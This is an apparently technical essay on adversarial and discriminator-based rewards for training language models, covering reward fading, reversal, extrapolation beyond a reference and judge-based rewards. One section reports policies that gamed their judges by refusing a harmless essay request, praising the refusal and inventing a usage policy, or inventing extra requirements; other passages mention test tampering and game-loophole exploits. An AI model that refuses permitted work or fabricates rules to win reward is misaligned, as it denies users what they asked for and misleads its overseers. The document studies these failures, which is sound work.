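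For professional documents and medical advice, a more attractive option is to have a model write each answer and an expert check it. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work cost $86, less than a quarter of the cost of producing it. If experts had reviewed GPT-5's work and redone the 61% that fell short, each demonstration would have cost about $307, only 15% less than having experts do everything. With a model whose work passed 85% of the time, the cost would be about $141. HealthBench suggests that experts' edits add less as models improve, but a reviewer can still catch rare, serious errors. GDPval's graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, or roughly 2% of all its work.

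Pooling human and model answers to the same prompts is less promising. Suppose half the positives come from each source, and the policy writes human-like answers 1% of the time and model-like answers 20% of the time. A human-like answer then has a log ratio of 3.9, compared with 0.9 for a model-like one. But a group of eight policy answers contains a human-like answer only 8% of the time and a model-like one 83% of the time, so the policy would move towards the model first. Using only one source for each kind of prompt avoids this problem. For example, people could write the stories and a model could answer the mathematics prompts.

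## What happens to the reward as the policy catches up with the reference?

A reward that estimates the density ratio weakens as the policy approaches the reference. If the policy becomes better than the reference in some respect, the reward is then higher for the worse answers. The three-answer example shows both effects. The reference still gives a correct, concise answer 60% of the time, a correct but padded answer 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The last three columns of the table show the log ratios that an ideal, newly trained discriminator would assign.

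| Stage | Policy (concise, padded, wrong) | Concise | Padded | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.10 | 0.41 | −1.79 |
| Almost level | 55%, 30%, 15% | 0.09 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Ahead | 75%, 22%, 3% | −0.22 | 0.31 | 1.20 |

When the policy has almost caught up with the reference, wrong answers still score lowest. But the difference in reward between a concise answer and a wrong one has fallen from 2.89 to 0.49, because the policy now gives each type of answer about as often as the reference does.

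In the last row, the policy makes fewer mistakes than the reference, and wrong answers score highest. With equal numbers of answers from each source, 10 out of every 13 wrong answers come from the reference, so a discriminator that treats a mistake as a sign of the reference is usually right. An update of the same size as in the earlier example would raise the policy's error rate from 3% to 5.6%, and further updates would move it towards the reference's 10%.

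The same thing happens in training on pairs. Among pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer is the positive in 93% at the start, 61% when the policy is almost level with the reference, and 22% when it is ahead. These pairs also become rarer, falling from 58% of all pairs to 22% and then 12%, so the reward model gets less data about correctness as the labels become less reliable.

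The first sign of a reversed reward might be padding rather than mistakes. At an error rate of 3%, 78% of groups of eight answers contain no wrong answers. In those groups, the reward can only compare concise answers with padded ones, and it scores the padded ones higher because the policy now pads less than the reference.

A good discriminator is more prone to this problem than a poor one, because a discriminator has to recognise mistakes before it can reward them. These experiments provide little direct evidence of the problem, since most of the policies were much weaker than their references. The closest comparison is VARL's experiment with a flawed verifier, where the policy ended up tampering with the tests less often than the reference did, contrary to the theory.

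### Why a small difference is hard to learn

As the policy catches up with the reference, the reward's scores shrink toward zero, but its errors do not. Suppose a discriminator estimates each log ratio by counting answer types in 100 answers from each source. For wrong answers, the true score goes from −1.79 at the start to −0.41 when the policy has almost caught up, while the standard error goes from about 0.31 to 0.38. The error is about a sixth as large as the score at the start and nearly as large as the score by the end.

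*JustOPD* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a student model is already close to its teacher. This setting has no discriminator. The teacher's probability is available for every token the student writes, so the density ratio u can be calculated exactly. The average of −log u over the student's tokens is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, and the value at a single token is a rough estimate of it.

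Write u = 1 + Δ, where Δ is never larger than some small number γ. Then

−log u = −Δ + Δ²/2 − …

Δ averages to zero over the student's tokens because both models' probabilities add up to one. The first term therefore adds nothing to the divergence, but it makes single estimates vary by an amount proportional to γ. The divergence comes from the second term and is proportional to γ². If the remaining difference halves, the noise in each estimate halves, but the divergence falls to a quarter of its previous value.

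The three-answer example behaves similarly. Between the first and second rows of the table, the divergence falls by a factor of 60, from 0.77 to 0.013, but the standard deviation of an estimate from one sampled answer falls only by a factor of 7.5, from 1.27 to 0.17. Estimating the divergence with an error no larger than the divergence itself therefore takes about three sampled answers in the first row and about 170 in the second.

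Zhang and colleagues also show that this is harmless in their setting. Adding Δ to each estimate cancels the noisy first term without changing the average. In the example, this lowers the later standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.025. The policy update needs no correction, because the rewards from the two versions of the estimate differ only by a constant, which has no effect on the update on average. Their experiments don't test this result, because their students stayed well short of the teacher. On school mathematics with short answers, the best student scored 81.8% and the teacher 93.5%.

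A discriminator can't use the same correction, because calculating Δ requires the ratio it is being trained to estimate. Its training loss has the same scaling problem. Learning a difference of size γ lowers the average loss in proportion to γ², while the loss on individual answers varies in proportion to γ. In the example, an ideal discriminator's cross-entropy is 0.156 lower than that of a constant 50% guess at the start, but only 0.003 lower when the policy has almost caught up. If the difference halves, the discriminator needs about four times as many answers to detect it, and the policy changes while they are being collected.

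### Why the updates stay large

GRPO usually divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose each score in the example also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| | At the start | Almost level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the true scores | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation including error | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| Share of the variance due to error | 5% | 76% |
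| Standard deviation after division | 1 | 1 |

The numbers that drive the update would shrink to about a quarter of their original size without the division. The division keeps them at that original size, even though three-quarters of their variance is now error. If the policy matched the reference exactly, all of the variance would be error, and the division would still scale the numbers up to full size.

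Even with a perfect discriminator, the division would keep the policy from settling at the reference. Without it, each update removes a fixed *fraction* of the remaining log ratios, so the steps get smaller as the policy approaches the reference. The division makes each update remove a roughly fixed *amount* instead, which depends on the learning rate. If that amount is 0.2 and the remaining scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the policy overshoots, leaving a standard deviation of 0.05 with the signs reversed. The next update takes it back to 0.15, and the policy keeps moving around the reference without reaching it.

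RARO leaves out the division, while Fanconi and colleagues keep it. Leaving it out is only a partial solution, because both use the optimiser AdamW, which also rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. Omitting the division still gives groups of answers with real differences in score more influence than groups whose scores are nearly equal.

Lowering the learning rate during training should help with both the noise and the overshooting. Fanconi and colleagues did this, while Wiliński and colleagues kept PARED's rate constant after a short warm-up. Limiting extreme scores matters less here because scores near the reference are small. When Fanconi and colleagues varied those limits for a 3-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% with no clear pattern, and was 58% without limits.

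### Comparing the answer with the expert's

Cai and colleagues argue that a critic judging one answer at a time finds it harder to tell the policy's answers from the expert's as the policy approaches the expert, and eventually has to guess. RARO's critic therefore compares the policy's answer with the expert's. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on DeepMath with a critic that saw only one answer, the policy's reward fluctuated much more and its accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 4.4-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error.

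This supports comparing answers, but it is weak evidence for the argument about guessing, because a policy that gets 41% of problems right is still far from an expert whose answers are all correct. A simpler explanation is that a critic given the expert's answer can check whether the policy's answer matches, while a critic without it may have to solve the problem itself.

Comparison also helps keep the reward signal from fading, at least on tasks like this one. If the critic detects that the two final answers agree, it can return a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. If it detects that the policy's answer is wrong, the policy gets a reward of 0. This difference of 0.6 stays the same as mistakes become rarer, whereas a log density ratio would shrink.

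Without a tie option, the critic would have to pick a winner even when the two answers were identical. It would be right half the time, so the policy would receive a reward of 0 or 1 at random. In a group of 16 correct answers, GRPO would then reinforce about half and discourage the rest. If the critic labels all 16 as ties, the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change.

The critic gets 0.55 for declaring a tie on DeepMath and 1 for correctly picking the expert, so it should pick an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. After about 150 training steps, it was declaring a tie around 70% of the time, far more often than the policy was right on the test problems. Unless the policy did much better on the training problems, many of those ties must have involved a wrong answer that the critic failed to identify with enough confidence, and the policy still got 0.6 for each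 one.

The evidence for the tie option is weaker than Cai and colleagues suggest when they call it crucial. Removing it lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, but that 2.7-point drop is no larger than its standard error. The exact rewards for a tie mattered little. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% as the critic's tie reward varied from 0.52 to 0.6 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6.

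### When the critic always declares a tie

The tie option can also stop training. A critic that can identify the expert in at most 55% of pairs gets the highest average reward by declaring a tie every time. All its judgements then receive the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for reinforcing one over another. The policy's answers all receive 0.6, so it stops learning too. Neither role can leave this state by itself, because both need variation in the rewards to learn.

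In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this collapse happened only without the critic's reasoning or its store of old answers. It would be easy to mistake for success from the rewards alone, because a policy that matched the expert perfectly would also tie every time. The low accuracy showed that the policy had not matched the expert.

The oscillation on poetry probably has a different cause, because RARO's policy never came close enough to the poets for a fading signal to be the main problem. The reward for a tie may have contributed. On poems, the critic got 0.5 for declaring a tie, no more than it could expect from guessing, so the reward did little to encourage ties when the critic was unsure. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. A policy that follows such a critic would keep changing direction even if it still had plenty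 to learn.

### What does an accuracy of 50% mean?

In theory, a discriminator's accuracy falls to 50% when the policy matches the reference. It also falls to 50% when the discriminator has stopped working, so a developer needs another measurement to tell which has happened.

Fanconi and colleagues compare the discriminator's accuracy with the policy's accuracy on held-out questions. They regard a fall towards 50% in the discriminator's accuracy as meaningful only if the policy also answers more questions correctly. If the learned reward rises or the discriminator's accuracy falls without a lasting improvement in the policy's accuracy, the reward no longer tracks performance on the task. They saw this mismatch more often when the reward model scored every token. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy scored 48.1% after SFT, 50.6% with a reward every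 15 tokens, and 43.8% with a reward for every token.

When the negatives include damaged expert solutions, an accuracy of 50% should be even weaker evidence that the policy has caught up than it is with ordinary source labels. A reward model that had learned to spot the damage would stay well above 50% even if the policy became perfect.

PARED's results show how differently AUC can behave. In this table, the distance is how far the policy's answers are from the demonstrations on the eight features. Each run used its own topic features, so distances are comparable only within a row. The judge compared each policy with the original model. The last column also gives the SFT model's score for runs that started from one.

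| Policy and reference | Starting model | AUC | Distance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 | Original | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.065 → 0.020 | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Original | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.028 → 0.006 | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3, GPT-5.1 | Original | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.154 → 0.138 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 | SFT | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.008 → 0.024 | 79.0% → 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 | SFT | 0.61 → 0.58 | 0.007 → 0.011 | 56.1% → 66.6% |
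| Gemma 3, GPT-5.1 | SFT | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.005 → 0.008 | 50.1% → 61.8% |

In the runs from the original models, AUC reflected whether the policy improved. It fell in both Qwen2.5 runs, where the policy moved closer to the demonstrations and the judge preferred the result. It hardly changed for Gemma, which improved little if at all.

In the runs from SFT models, AUC was almost uninformative. It started fairly close to 0.5 and stayed there, while the policies improved according to the judge and moved away from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues point out that an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that two distributions are equal. Here it means only that a simple eight-feature model could barely separate them. A developer could check for remaining differences by training a new, more powerful discriminator on the final policy's answers. If it easily separates them from the reference answers,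 the policy has not matched the reference.

AUC also can't show which of the two sources is better. In the three-answer example, the ideal discriminator's AUC is 0.78 at the start, 0.53 when the policy is almost as good as the reference and 0.58 when it is better. A small rise after a long fall could therefore mean either that the policy has overtaken the reference or that it has become worse again.

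An AUC well below 0.5 means that the discriminator is out of date and the policy has learned to outscore the reference on it, as in PARED's frozen run. An up-to-date discriminator shouldn't stay that low, because it could do better by reversing its scores.

An AUC slightly below 0.5 can be harmless. If the discriminator in the example had kept its original scores, its AUC would be 0.42 once the policy was ahead, because the policy would be making fewer mistakes than the reference. But the frozen run's AUC of 0.076 was too low to explain this way, since a 3-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be better than GPT-5.1 so consistently.

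### Keeping a signal after the gap has closed

In some methods, the fading signal marks a natural stopping point. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which has no separate reward model. In each round, the latest policy answers the training prompts, and a loss much like DPO's then trains the next policy to prefer the demonstrations to those answers. SPIN's central theorem is that this process reaches its optimum only when the policy's distribution matches that of the demonstrations.

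Once the policy matches the reference, the positives and negatives come from the same distribution, so their effects cancel on average, though usually not within a single pair, because the two answers still differ. With a limited number of pairs, these differences don't fully average out, so the policy would keep drifting around the reference distribution. Noise dominates a learned reward there for the same reason.

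*Triplets Better Than Pairs* describes T-SPIN, a later version that adds a third answer, from the initial policy. The model learns to prefer the demonstration to the latest policy's answer, and the latest policy's answer to the initial policy's. The second comparison remains useful after the first has weakened. In the example, when the policy is almost level with the reference, the log ratios between the policy and the initial policy are 1.01 for concise answers, 0.41 for padded ones and −1.39 for wrong ones.

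However, this comparison favours every change since the start of training, including bad ones. If the policy's answers have become too long, the reward model still learns to prefer them to the initial policy's shorter answers. Only the comparison with the demonstrations can correct this, and its signal fades as the policy catches up.

Reward models that keep old policy answers as negatives get a similar benefit. PARED gives half the weight in each refit to its original training data, so about half of the negatives always come from the initial policy. In the example, that mixture gives these scores:

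| Stage | Concise | Padded | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost level | 0.47 | 0.18 | −1.32 |
| Ahead | 0.23 | 0.36 | −1.15 |

Wrong answers now score lowest even after the policy has overtaken the reference, so old negatives may be one way for the policy to surpass the reference. RARO's store of answers should have a similar effect at first, but the effect should weaken as the store fills with more recent answers.

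Old negatives help only where the initial policy was worse than the reference. In this example, the initial policy padded 20% of its answers and the reference padded 30%, so a reward model trained on the mixture still learns to treat padding as a sign of the reference. Once the policy is better than the reference, padded answers score higher than concise ones, just as they did without the old negatives.

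## Can the policy become better than its reference?

If training succeeds perfectly, the policy gives every answer as often as the reference does, including its mistakes, and the reward no longer favours any change. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (SPIN) acknowledges that a fixed set of human answers therefore limits the trained model's performance.

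The policy can become at most a little better than the reference's average, by dropping some of the reference's variety. Suppose the reference answers each question correctly 60% of the time and gives many different wrong answers the rest of the time. A policy that always gave the reference's most common answer would be right every time. But if the reference usually makes the same mistake on a question, this policy would always make it.

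### Continuing past the reference

In the three-answer example, the policy failed to imitate the reference but became better than it, because the reward model was never refitted. By the end, about 1% of the policy's answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the reference's.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, use the same effect deliberately in a method called ExOPD. It trains a student on a teacher whose token probabilities are available. The reward is λ log(p(y)/π₀(y)), where p is the teacher and π₀ is normally the student before training, and a KL penalty with a weight of 1 holds the student close to π₀. The best policy under this objective is proportional to

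π₀(y) × (p(y)/π₀(y))^λ.

With λ = 1, this is exactly the teacher. With λ = 2, the three-answer example gives 79% concise, 20% padded and 1% wrong answers, the same percentages as the overshoot.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make mathematics and code specialists from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then trained the original model on these specialists. With λ above 1, the student outperformed all of its teachers on average across four mathematics and three coding benchmarks. None of the other methods they compared did this consistently. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so a biased judge can't explain the result. But the teachers were the same size as the student and had started from the same weights, so they differed from it mostly in what reinforcement learning had added. With a larger teacher, λ above 1 still beat ordinary distillation, but the two models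 then also differed in habits unrelated to skill.

Extrapolation exaggerates those habits too. If a habit appears in 50% of the reference's answers and 20% of the initial policy's, it would appear in 80% of the trained policy's answers with λ = 2 and 94% with λ = 3.

A developer who has only the reference's text could train a discriminator to tell it from the initial policy's text, then freeze the discriminator and use its log ratio as the reward. λ is then one divided by the weight of the KL penalty. GAD uses a weight of 0.001, so λ would be 1,000 if GRPO did not also rescale the rewards. It is therefore unsurprising that answers grew to 1,300 tokens when Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator.

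### Why three headings became 81

Geng and colleagues showed how far a policy can go beyond its training data. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on answers with fixed numbers of bold headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
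| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

In the fourth row, both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model already wrote, yet training on the difference between them raised its heading count nearly fourteenfold. The last two rows show that the difference caused the increase, since reversing it had the opposite effect and removing it had almost no effect. If the same worked for accuracy, a model could become more accurate than either of the answers it was trained on.

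But the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, which no reader would want. The pairs show that three headings are better than two, but not that 81 are too many. A preference for accuracy has a limit, because an answer can't be more than fully correct, but preferences for length, confidence and warmth don't, and a reference that is better than the policy may well show more of all three. SFT on nine headings also overshot, to 24.6, so this model may be unusually easy to push towards headings.

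### When can two weak teachers improve a stronger student?

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect for logistic regression, in which a classifier adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. Two teachers label the same examples, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. On average, each update moves the student's weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse one's.

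Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the correct ones, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. Write α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. The student improves, with high probability and the right amount of training, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0.

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how much the update would reinforce the student's existing errors. It is the dot product of the student's weights and the difference between the teachers' weights, after the correct direction is removed from both. The condition doesn't require either teacher to be better than the student.

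Geng and colleagues consider a student that is 80% accurate and two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student, because random errors in so many dimensions hardly overlap.

Language models' errors are not random in this way, because models learn from much the same web pages and often from each other's outputs. In the example, the useful signal is 0.096, and a correlation of about 0.16 between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors would cancel it.

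The improvement can also be very small. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the student in the example peaks at about 80.2%. Training it indefinitely would lower it to about 57%, below both teachers, because its weights would become almost entirely the difference between the teachers' weights. Tülu gained 6.2 points from a pair of small Qwen models, so the theorem helps explain why such training can work but not how much it can achieve.

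### Ranked and damaged demonstrations

Robotics researchers had already used differences in quality between demonstrations to surpass a demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The reward model scores each moment, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it to give the better of two demonstrations a higher total. Because the labels record quality, nothing in the training requires the best demonstration to receive the highest possible reward.

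They tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 poor demonstrations of each. The trained policy beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, which tries to match the demonstrations, did worse than the average demonstration in all but one game. (The figures come from the best of three training runs, which flatters every method somewhat.)

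T-REX's failures were just as large. In Hero, it scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Q*bert, it scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but it did so by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had done. The learned reward for Q*bert predicted real scores poorly, so the high score was partly luck.

T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings on a simulated hopping robot. It also worked when the researchers ranked demonstrations only by when a learning program had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better.

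Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for demonstrations to come with rankings. Their method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes it act randomly more and more often. More randomness should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks the results by how random the policy was. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In one of the eight, Q*bert again, it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

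They also proved that the policy is guaranteed to surpass the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance by more than the combined effect of errors in the learned reward and in the policy's training. Errors in the reward can count at every step, so even small ones add up over a long task. A careless demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass than an excellent one, which is discouraging for developers whose reference is already very strong.

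*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that adding noise may not steadily lower performance on complex tasks. It also notes that both methods keep the learned reward fixed, which can cause problems when the policy reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

For language models, the closest equivalent of T-REX is Geng and colleagues' ranking of answers by model size. The closest equivalent of D-REX is Fanconi and colleagues' use of damaged solutions, and the policies trained with them hardly improved. Neither experiment used several graded levels of damage. Random noise would be a poor way to damage text, because the reward model could rank the damaged answers by grammar alone, and the policy's grammar is already good.

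### Letting a verifier decide what is correct

With a verifier, the policy can become correct more often than its reference, because the verifier's verdict doesn't depend on the reference. Damani and colleagues show that VARL's average reward is the policy's pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely its correct answers resemble the demonstrations. That measure is highest when the correct answers match the demonstrations, but the pass rate can rise to 100% whatever the reference's pass rate is.

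This also prevents the reversal described in the previous section. When the policy's correct answers look exactly like the reference's, each one earns 0.5 from an ideal discriminator, while a wrong answer earns nothing, however rare mistakes have become.

VARL's experiments on language models don't yet show a policy surpassing its reference on the main task. The trained policies still failed to fix many of the bugs that human programmers had fixed, and their stories usually lost to the human ones. However, VARL did produce a policy that tampered with tests less often than its reference, o4-mini.

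### Judges that the policy learns to deceive

When there is no verifier, a judge can replace the source label. The policy can then get a higher reward for an answer better than the reference's, if the judge rates it as better.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The judges provided the reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

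When the judges didn't reason, every policy eventually scored high with its own judge and low with gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented it.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but when the researchers inspected 100 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found that every one used the same trick to score well. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the policy refused, marked its response as finished, praised the refusal as correct and made up a usage policy that banned such essays. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to target this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

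The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training and judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing section, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8%. It made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

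The judges' accuracy did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet only the policies trained with the smaller judge earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b.

An online discriminator would probably have detected the Llama policy's trick of refusing harmless requests and then praising itself, because a good reference doesn't do this. Combining a judge with a discriminator might therefore be safer than using either alone. VARL's story experiment combined them but didn't test for this kind of deliberate deception.

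### Changing the answers being compared

A developer can also raise the limit on the policy's quality by switching to a stronger reference once the policy has caught up. The SPIN paper suggests a changing target as future work. Ye and colleagues trained policies against two different references, but in separate runs, so they did not test switching references during training. This approach does not work for the strongest models, because there is no better model to use as the reference.

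Another possibility is to collect several answers to each prompt from the same reference and keep the best. If the reference is right 60% of the time, at least one of four independent answers is right 97% of the time, so a policy that matched the selected answers could be much better than the reference's average. The selection needs a verifier or a judge, but only before training, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. Tülu 3 selected positives like this for DPO, although from several models. GAD and RARO use one reference answer per prompt, so their results don't show how well selection works with a discriminator.

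*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both newer positives and older negatives on language models. It started from self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several answers, scores them itself and trains on them with DPO, using the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. As the model improves, even its worst answers become good. The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine during training.

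Their version has two stages in each round:

1. The initial model and the current model each write seven answers. The current model scores them all. Its own best answer becomes the positive, and the worst of the fourteen becomes the negative. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
2. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the existing positive, that answer replaces it. DPO on the updated pairs produces the model for the next round.

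When both the positive and negative examples were changed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won 29.4% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% under ordinary self-rewarding with about the same amount of computation. This result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The model also graded its own answers throughout, so any mistaken standards could persist from one round to the next.

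### Have any policies really passed their references?

GAD has the best-known claim. Its 14-billion-parameter policy outscored its reference, GPT-5-Chat, on all four of Ye and colleagues' test sets. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy did so on two, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on one. In all seven cases, GPT-4o was the judge and the policy's answers were 32% to 77% longer than GPT-5-Chat's.

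Length can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote answers just as long on the main test but still scored well below GPT-5-Chat. A reasonable reading is that training made the larger policies better and that their extra length helped them outscore GPT-5-Chat. Having people compare answers of similar length from the policy and GPT-5-Chat would help settle this.

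The same paper also used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the reference for the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy outscored Qwen2.5 on two of the four test sets, by 0.8 and 1.1 points, and scored slightly lower on the other two. GPT-4o was again the judge.

A student sometimes outperforms its teacher because the teacher isn't performing at its best. *Beyond Single Tokens* (Hoogeboom, Ruhe et al., 2026) studies text diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once over a series of steps. They choose the tokens within a step independently of each other, which causes errors that build up. Students were trained to match the teacher's distribution in fewer steps, yet some outperformed their teachers. A student can learn to coordinate the tokens it chooses together, and so avoid some of the errors the teacher makes when it generates text. The method can also train students on a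 sharpened version of the teacher that favours its more probable tokens, much like the policy that always gives the reference's most common answer.

Hoogeboom and colleagues also warn against the usual measure of quality for such models, the probability that another language model assigns to the text, because ungrammatical text with many repeated words can score well. They propose a different measure, based on how training on the text would change a trained language model's weights. Text like the model's original training data should, on average, leave the weights almost unchanged.
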